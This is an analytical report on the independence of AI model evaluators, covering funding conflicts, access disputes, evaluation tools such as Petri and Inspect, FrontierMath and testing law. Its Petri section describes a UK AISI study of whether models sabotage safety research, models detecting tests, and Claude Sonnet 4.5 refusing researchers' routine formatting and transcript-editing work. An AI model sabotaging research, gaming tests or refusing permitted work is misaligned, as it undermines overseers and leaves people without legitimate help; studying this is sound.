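Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo was disputing whether it would get even the access OpenAI had described. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

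The word "initial" is important to OpenAI's case because the announcement had split Apollo's work into two stages, so a narrow start would not by itself break the agreement. But the announcement also said that in the first stage Apollo would get access to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and researchers who could provide context. "Selected" leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion, but the list is still difficult to read as one part of one model's training. If Meinke described the offer accurately, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced.

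The difference would determine what Apollo can conclude. Access to one part of one model's training could provide some evidence on whether training rewarded subversion, one of the four claims Apollo set out to check. It would provide almost no evidence on whether models attempted subversion during internal use, because internal use spans many models and teams. In a memo Faisal quotes, Nightingale likewise judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

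Apollo was able to disclose the problem in December, well before its final reports. Under many earlier agreements, readers might have learned of it only from a cautious sentence about limitations, or not at all. Chen's response suggests that speaking up during the work may still strain relations with the host, and Apollo needs OpenAI's agreement for any access it hasn't yet received. The talks were still going on as of December 5.

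## Who pays evaluators and whether it affects findings

METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo Research asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate. Both set their rules with conflicts of interest in mind, but critics think neither rule goes far enough, because some investors, donors and former employees have ties to both developers and evaluators. Studies of other industries give good reason to worry about such conflicts, but it is much harder to show that money has changed a published finding about an AI model.

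### Where the money comes from

METR relies mainly on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes its first large grant, about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, which was part of about $38 million for a joint project with the think tank RAND. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times the size of that first grant. A reserve of that size makes METR more independent, since it could lose access to a company and still pay its staff.

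Developers also give METR free tokens, the small chunks of text they bill for when someone uses a model. METR calls these tokens "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for testing the donor's own model are hard to object to, but those for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a gift, because METR would otherwise have to buy them.

Apollo Research sells its work, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. Apollo presents fees as the best option until the field develops something better. One argument for fees is that a contract has a stated price and ends with the job, whereas the recipient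 of a gift may worry about what would stop the next one.

Some evaluators sell the tools they use. Goodfire, for example, studies OpenAI's models with its own platform. Such a company might go easy on a customer, but it might also exaggerate the problems its product solves.

Governments pay for their own evaluators and for some outside work. The British taskforce that became UK AISI started in 2023 with £100 million. METR counts UK AISI as a supporter and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need a developer's money, but it may still need the developer's permission. For example, Anthropic was able to refuse UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

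### Accenture as customer and evaluator

The largest sums so far come from a deal between a developer and its evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that attacks Anthropic's models, assesses their alignment and tests their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That is an average of $200 million a year each, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months. The $1 billion is not a contract price, and neither company has said how much of it will pay for testing Anthropic's models.

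*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the evaluator's work directly, although the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet, which was Anthropic's reason for going ahead.

Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other businesses adopt the models it will evaluate, and a report that Claude was unsafe could cost it sales. Pooled funding would replace the fee but would not remove this conflict of interest.

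A limit on how much an auditor may earn from one client wouldn't cover this conflict either, because Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are unlikely to come near any such limit.

### What the hundred researchers asked for

On September 18, the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Joy Buolamwini and Miles Brundage were among those who signed, all in a personal capacity. They asked AI companies to accept five conditions:

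- Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose their conflicts. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant commercial business with them, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, who may say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only a short list of interests, such as security and privacy.
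- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such results.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff.

On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition about other business. But the signatories did not object to fees themselves, so they asked for less than Anthropic says it wants on who should pay. They also did not say how the protected funding would work.

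Several signatories run specialist evaluators that may compete with Accenture, so a rule against other commercial business would help them. But the conditions would also bind their own organisations. Transluce's chief executive signed, and two months later Transluce accepted access at OpenAI that it admits is not employee-like.

### Gyges's case against METR

METR looks better than Accenture by these standards because it takes no fee and doesn't sell Claude. Gyges made the strongest criticism of METR's independence two days before the letter. Several of his facts come from METR's disclosures, but his conclusions often go beyond them.

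| Claim | What the public record shows | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| METR refuses cash but takes tokens | METR confirms it | That the tokens are worth many millions of dollars |
| Investors in Anthropic fund METR indirectly | METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded under its old name, Open Philanthropy | That a $10 million grant from a RAND programme was Coefficient's money and meant for METR all along |
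| METR's staff are too close to the companies | METR disclosed strong social ties and an office in a research centre, Constellation, that also hosts AI company staff | That the ties would disqualify METR under accountants' rules |
| METR is too small | METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team | That only a tiny fraction of them evaluate models |
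| Anthropic can end the access | No law requires Anthropic to let METR in | That METR softens its reports to stay |

Gyges admits he can't prove the story about RAND. METR's list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it doesn't settle the matter.

METR declines donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but the rule as stated on its website doesn't cover shareholders. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of the money it distributes from Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, for their support.

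These donors may still want METR to be tough. They also gave to AI safety when it was an obscure cause, and people who fear a catastrophe have reason to want bad news early. There is no public evidence that a donor has tried to change a METR report. But it makes little sense for a rule to exclude a junior engineer at Anthropic and admit one of its first investors. METR could extend the rule to large shareholders, though it might lose some of its biggest supporters.

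Coefficient Giving, which funded METR when it began, also has personal ties to Anthropic. Its former leader, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He is thanked in some of METR's early papers. This doesn't show a tie between Anthropic and the people who now write METR's reports.

Under METR's policy on such ties, staff must write down every potential conflict in full and then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

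The American rules for accountants are fairly similar. They name spouses, partners and close relatives, then set a general test of whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor impartial. An accountant who had only been friends with a client's staff would fall under that general test, so Gyges is too confident that METR would have to step aside. The main difference is that a regulator can overrule an accountant's view of their own impartiality, while METR judges its own. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. METR should do this, as it would cost very little out of $71 million.

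He doubted that METR had even a handful of people who really evaluate models. Within weeks, METR had six such people at Anthropic alone, though that is too few to watch the whole company.

His harshest charge is that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was a malicious lie and that METR became complicit by not correcting it. Nothing in the public record shows what Amodei intended. METR had denied being an auditor and warned readers in June not to treat its work as formal oversight, but it wrote both statements before Amodei made the comparison.

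### The same names across the field

In November, Bak-Coleman extended the charge to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose twelve member organisations include METR and Transluce. He mapped links between AI companies, charities connected to effective altruism and the evaluators. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He used AI extensively to build the map and asked readers to report mistakes, so its details need checking.

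Some of the links are easy to confirm. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. He signed the Forum's letter as a co-founder of AIUC, which helped develop the assurance product Avani Desai praised. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

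Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for evaluators called "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is a fair test of public trust, but it represents motives less fairly. Many of the donor-funded AI evaluators exist to warn that the donors' investments are dangerous, and inventing such warnings would be an odd way to help an investor.

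Some investors have moved their stakes in Anthropic into charitable vehicles, a common defence that Bak-Coleman expects his critics to raise. This removes the personal profit, but the charity's budget then rises and falls with the company's value, so a damaging report about the company could reduce the money available for evaluators' grants.

### Whether money has changed a finding

METR's record gives some reason to think its ties to Anthropic haven't made it lenient. In October 2026, METR published the results of an exercise at OpenAI similar to the one that exposed holes in Anthropic's monitoring in March. Over three weeks, a METR employee and someone from the research group Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities. If METR favoured Anthropic, one might expect its March report to be more favourable than its October one. However, two exercises are too few to rule out favouritism,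 and nobody has scored the flaws on a common scale.

METR has also corrected Anthropic on a sensitive number, which an evaluator anxious to please its host could easily have let pass. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up its researchers got from AI as large but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

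Bias would be harder to spot where the evidence is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. An evaluator friendly to the developer could choose the interpretation that favors it without lying or even noticing, and readers would have no way to tell.

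An unpaid evaluator can still be vulnerable to pressure over what it writes. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off on the final version. A paid evaluator with a firm right to publish might be freer than an unpaid one without that right.

A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that drug and medical device studies with manufacturer funding reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. No similar comparison exists for AI, because paid and unpaid evaluators have not tested the same models on the same questions often enough.

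### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to have a private environmental audit every year. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half the plants to audits under new rules and left the rest under the old system.

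The new rules changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor visited which plant.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

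Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the misreporting came more from the old system than from the dishonesty of particular auditors.

The Gujarat trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund, so it doesn't prove that pooled funding works on its own. Auditors who expected someone to repeat their measurements had good reason to be accurate, whoever paid them. The higher fee may also have helped, since a thorough audit costs more than a made-up one.

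Other differences limit the lesson for AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, whereas two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous even after seeing the same evidence. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so no auditor depended on any single one, but there are only a few frontier developers. The plants cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and could punish them. An honest report on an AI company might change nothing if no regulator can act on it.

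METR doesn't fit the old Gujarat system neatly either, because Anthropic chooses METR but doesn't pay it. Accenture fits it almost perfectly.

The repeat measurements would be the easiest part for AI evaluators to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests, or check a few of its factual claims against the developer's records. This would work well for questions such as whether the developer ran the tests it described, but badly for broad judgements of risk. The developer would also have to give another outside team access, which may be the main obstacle.

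### Other ways to pay evaluators

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and METR already discloses a good deal. Readers can then discount a report, but they can't know by how much. Disclosure can also come too late, as it did when OpenAI's funding of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath became widely known only after the work was well under way.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between audit firms and AI companies, and OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators include some. A long ban in both directions would deprive a small field of expertise, because many of the people who know how a frontier company trains its models learned it by working at one. The rule should be stricter for evaluators who move to developers. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to assess the company leniently, while a former employee can sell their shares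 and stay off its assessments for a year or two.

Randomly assigning evaluators would help less in AI than it did in Gujarat. If only two or three teams can investigate whether a model is scheming against its developer, a lottery among them changes little, and the company may have a close relationship with all of them. Randomising what the evaluators examine would make more sense. A draw could select which training runs, internal deployments or safety claims get a full check, so the company couldn't prepare only a few of them for inspection.

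Anthropic has said its preferred remedy is a pooled levy. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and decide which auditor examines which company. Developers would no longer choose or pay their own auditors. But the fees would be voluntary, and a company that expected a bad report would have the most reason to stay out. Congress could make the levy compulsory, or the government could refuse to buy models from companies that didn't pay.

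The proposal relies on private auditors partly because Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, expect recent Supreme Court decisions to leave federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They want the government to oversee the auditors instead of doing the testing itself. But a clearinghouse that holds all the money and makes all the assignments would be an obvious target for the same influence. It would help to give its board fixed terms, publish the formula for the fees, and let philanthropists keep funding evaluators outside the system.

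Anthropic could act without waiting for Congress. It expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately deep audit costs $1 million or more. Anthropic could commit even a tenth of its annual investment, for several years, to a trust whose board it did not appoint, and let the board choose the evaluators. The board would probably not choose a firm that depends on Claude for its income. Other developers could join later.

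## Who builds the tests and what they measure

Even evaluators with plenty of money and good access usually take their testing software, and many of their questions, from someone else. Most of this software is free to download. The people who maintain it decide which tests come ready to run, how it scores answers and which faults to fix first.

### Four tools and their owners

| Tool | What it does | Who began it | Who develops it now |
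|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs and scores tests of many kinds | UK AISI | UK AISI, with outside contributors |
| Petri | Uses one AI model to probe another for worrying behaviour | Anthropic | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, with UK AISI |
| Docent | Searches records of AI agents' work for problems | Transluce | Transluce |
| Promptfoo | Tests businesses' AI applications for security flaws | A start-up of the same name | The start-up, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026 |

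Other evaluators depend heavily on Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and a METR engineer called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. UK AISI says it receives £66 million a year in government funding. Its *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the package record for a September release, lists the institute as author and gives the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

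*Case Study* (Allaire, 2024) presented Inspect as a way for public bodies in particular to work together on safety testing. J.J. Allaire created Inspect and led its development as an employee of the institute, and he later founded Meridian Labs. His account on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, lists Inspect, its library of tests, Petri and two of Petri's companion tools. Other people may also be able to publish these packages, but a small group maintains software that the British government, METR, Apollo and Anthropic all use. As a result, the tools work well together, but a mistake or a change of priorities could affect many evaluators at once.

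Docent helps evaluators examine records of AI agents' work, each of which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The evaluator writes a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a language model applies it to each record. Evaluators who would rather not depend on Transluce can use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use it.

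Promptfoo's customers are mostly businesses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) describes how Promptfoo began as an open-source framework in 2024 and grew into a commercial platform. Neither company disclosed the acquisition price. OpenAI (2026) planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents at work, and told SecurityWeek that it would keep improving the open-source version. A business choosing between OpenAI's agents and a competitor's might now compare them using software that OpenAI controls, although it is normal for a software company to buy a tool to test its own products.

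### What an open licence doesn't give you

If OpenAI neglected the free version of Promptfoo, users could copy the code and maintain their own version, but they would have to fix every bug themselves, which few would want to do. An open licence protects users from losing a tool but gives them no say over what the official version contains.

It also doesn't pay anyone to maintain the tool. Arcadia Impact maintains Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests for Inspect, under contract to UK AISI. In September 2025 the library's users included METR and the British and American government institutes. Arcadia had asked for enough money to double the project's staff from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3, but after budget limits and a new tax requirement, it could afford 1.2.

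Staff at the government institutes told Arcadia about tests that crashed and, worse, tests that failed unnoticed, for instance because a model had found a way to cheat. Users had to repeat each other's checks. Arcadia appealed for $50,000 to cover the next three months and got it from a few grantmakers. One of them, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, gave $10,000 and thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions. The code was open to everyone throughout, but that did little to help an institute that needed a bug fixed before a model's release.

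The question of defaults is more pressing for Petri because its first owner, Anthropic, also makes models. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, it transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other companies and researchers to see the results as neutral.

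Many of Anthropic's choices remain after the move. The first release came with a study that used 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now lists just over 170, so most of them probably date from Anthropic's time. The same guide lists 38 built-in ways to score a conversation. Its example commands use one Claude model to conduct the test and another to judge it, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the model under test. Users can replace any of this, but those short on time will probably copy the example.

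There is no sign that Anthropic rigged Petri in its own favour. The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best overall in Petri's first study, which covered 14 models. Petri could still favour Anthropic's models unintentionally, because a company is likely to write scenarios about faults it has already thought of, and it has probably trained its models to avoid those faults.

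### A sabotage test built on Petri

UK AISI has gone further than most users in rebuilding Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company.

In Petri, an evaluator model conducts the test. It receives a description of a scenario, then writes the standing instructions for the model under test, plays the user and makes up the tool results. If the model under test refuses, or remarks that this looks like a test, the evaluator model can rewind the conversation and try something else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the evaluator model throughout, even when it was also the model under test.

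| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| One model stages a scenario for another and can rewind it | Anthropic, in designing Petri |
| How the evaluator model tends to behave | Anthropic, in training Sonnet 4.5 |
| Using Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator model | UK AISI, after informal early trials |
| The danger to test for and the scenarios | UK AISI |
| The tools and instructions in the simulated workplace | UK AISI, copying Anthropic's Claude Code |
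| Which models' full reasoning the evaluators could read | The developers. UK AISI could read the Claude models' reasoning but not GPT-5's |
| Whether a suspicious conversation was really sabotage | UK AISI staff, after an AI grader had flagged it |

Souly and colleagues rebuilt the simulated workplace because standard Petri's version often had suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and used them to build an imitation of Claude Code. In 74% of comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 rated conversations from the new version as less test-like than those from standard Petri. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time. The models found the sabotage scenarios easier to spot, often because the stakes were unusually high.

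The evaluators found no confirmed sabotage. The AI grader flagged a few conversations, but in the sample that staff read, the models had good reasons for what they did or had misunderstood the task. The two newer Claude models often refused to help with the research, though some of those refusals depended on how the evaluators had instructed Sonnet 4.5. They told it to get the other model to "sneakily sabotage the task", which sometimes led it to make innocent work sound suspect. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them, which models sometimes refused. When Souly and colleagues removed the pressure to elicit sabotage from ordinary research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often and the early Opus 4.5 slightly more often.

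Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the evaluators. One researcher asked it to tidy the formatting of some scenario descriptions, and it refused because the research involved deception. Another asked it to edit transcripts to include statements by the models under test that they were in real use, and it helped only after the researcher wrote out why the work mattered. Nobody at Anthropic had tried to obstruct the study, but when evaluators use a company's model for their everyday work, the company's training can limit which tasks it will help with.

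GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, while the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it was allowed to reason first, but this comparison means little because the evaluators could not read GPT-5's reasoning. The study also used only one evaluator model, Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show how much that choice affected the results. Rerunning some of the scenarios with another company's model as the evaluator would be a fairly easy way to find out.

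Petri's developers have since made its tests more realistic, but this tends to give some choices about the test back to the company being tested. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the evaluator model real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its simulations then passed for real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Outsiders may need that company's help to get such material. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes running the model inside a real product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which supplies the instructions and tools that the evaluator model would otherwise invent. Giving up some control over the test is worthwhile for anyone who wants to know how the product behaves, as long as the report states which parts of the test came from the product's maker.

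### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for a test's questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that AI companies would not accidentally train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models.

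That same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the problems, and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this until the story spread in January 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was also preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest it had been trained on the other solutions.

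The held-back set was a good idea, but it was not ready when OpenAI announced its score, so nobody could use it to check that score. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The public model differed from the December one, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so this result isn't evidence of cheating. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The damage was mostly to trust, and Epoch could have avoided much of it by telling the mathematicians who was paying before they wrote anything.

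### NIST's blind test data

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which withholds test data from developers from the start. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers and other experts can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST will test leading models on them and send the contributors the results. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same hidden questions. NIST supplies the scoring in both cases.

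FrontierMath's sponsor owned the problems and could read most of the answers. In AITE, a public agency holds the data, and participating developers know beforehand that they won't see it. AITE could also help researchers who have a good question but no computers to test it on, as was common among the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied. NIST still decides which contributions to accept, and will take only a few at first.

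The questions may not stay secret after the first test of a model that runs on its developer's servers, so NIST would need either new questions for each test or something like the secure enclave that Google DeepMind tried.

AITE is also voluntary and covers very little so far. It starts with models that handle both images and text, and tests them on quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warns against reading early scores as a guide to performance elsewhere, or as government approval of a product.

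### What developers report about social impact

What evaluators choose to measure is easier to see across many published results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, most of which were entirely by outsiders. They scored the detail in each on seven subjects, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. They also interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers.

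Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' work 2.64. The table gives the averages for four large developers' release reports.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
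| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The real gap between developers and outsiders is probably smaller than the gap in their average scores. A developer's report that ignored a subject scored 0 for it, whereas the researchers found outside studies largely by searching for that subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, so a badly designed test could score 3 if the report described it fully. The researchers left out joint tests with METR, Apollo and UK AISI, which mostly concern other dangers. A low score therefore doesn't mean a company tests little overall.

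Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject. Outsiders had published much more on bias, which anyone can test by querying a model. They concentrated on well-known models, mostly American and then Chinese, so a model popular in a smaller market may get little scrutiny from anyone.

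### A hundred thousand scores

In June 2026, many of the same researchers published *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues), a system that gathers published test results and flags what is missing from them. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results from leaderboards, developers and outside evaluators.

Most results lacked the information needed to repeat the test. The system grouped results by model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% of these combinations were missing at least one basic setting, such as how randomly the model chose its words or how long its answers could be. Where developers and outsiders had both tested a model on the same benchmark, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported none.

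For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported any results. The system found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. Some of those differences may come from chance or different settings, but readers can't tell without knowing the settings.

The study's most striking figure on documentation, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information the system looks for, needs more caution. The system takes much of that information from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which had entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no entry, so the figure may partly reflect what the system could import rather than what the benchmark's creators had written. The collection also leans towards English-language tests and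 the most advanced models.

Developers were the only source for 15.1% of the results on AI agents but 0.8% of those on safety. Outsiders were at least testing safety themselves. Agents may get less outside testing because running them for hours is expensive.

### Why some subjects go untested

Some of these gaps can be explained by the difficulty of measuring the subjects, though critics of the AI safety community's influence might take them as evidence that companies and funders control the agenda. People Reuel and colleagues interviewed complained that good tests of most social impacts don't exist and take a very long time to design. Privacy and labour conditions are especially hard to measure reliably.

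*Best Practice*, the government institutes' shared guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only existing tests that a machine can score. It warns that automatic scoring also pulls evaluators, without anyone intending it, towards whatever a machine can easily score, even when that is only a stand-in for what they want to know. It advises evaluators to check a representative sample of the machine's scores against human judgements, and to keep the questions they use to adjust a test separate from those behind the final result.

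Starting with existing tests is sensible for a small team. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French institute advises working out which decision a result will inform and beginning with a cheap test. But the shared guidance covers neither how to build a new test nor studies of whether AI helps people carry out a task. Evaluators who follow it will tend to test what others have already tested, so a subject with no existing test can stay neglected for years even if nobody suppresses it.

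Developers used to disclose more about energy use and emissions, but the detail fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Difficulty can't explain this decline. Academic and nonprofit developers, who usually have less money, reported energy use and emissions better than companies did. One interviewee from a commercial developer said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies stayed silent to avoid looking bad. Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

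Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common such motives are, but the motives fit the timing better than a lack of methods does. The two kinds of gap also need different remedies. A funder could pay researchers to develop a better privacy test, which they could try on any model they could query. But even with funding, outsiders can only estimate how much electricity a company used to train its model until the company discloses the figure.

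## What laws and government agreements guarantee

Few laws require a company to let outsiders test its AI model. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a company that refuses. No law in force in the European Union or the United States gives a private evaluator such as METR a similar right to test a leading company's unreleased model.

The table compares the main laws and agreements, including several voluntary ones and a bill that Congress has not passed.

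| Instrument | Who tests, and who picks them | What they can see | Publication | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | No duty to publish | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Qualified outsiders, picked by the company | "Adequate" access, which can include model internals | Evaluators can publish tests of released models, normally within 30 working days | The company must show in another way that it meets the AI Act |
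| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Researchers must publish free of charge | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody gains a right to test | The company's safety framework and summaries of its tests | The company publishes both | Up to $1 million per violation of its duties |
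| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody gains a right to test | Much the same as in California | The company publishes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Auditors and licensed verifiers, hired by the company | Unredacted records, for the verifiers | A redacted audit report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| US review framework of August 2026 (voluntary) | Federal officials | Nearly finished closed models, for up to 30 days | The framework itself is secret | No known penalty |
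| White House Accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor or evaluator, hired by the company | Not specified | Not specified | No penalty |
| Agreements with the US and UK government institutes (voluntary) | The institute | Whatever the company offers | Depends on the agreement | No penalty |

### The Commission's power to test a model

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a malicious user might, but the Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

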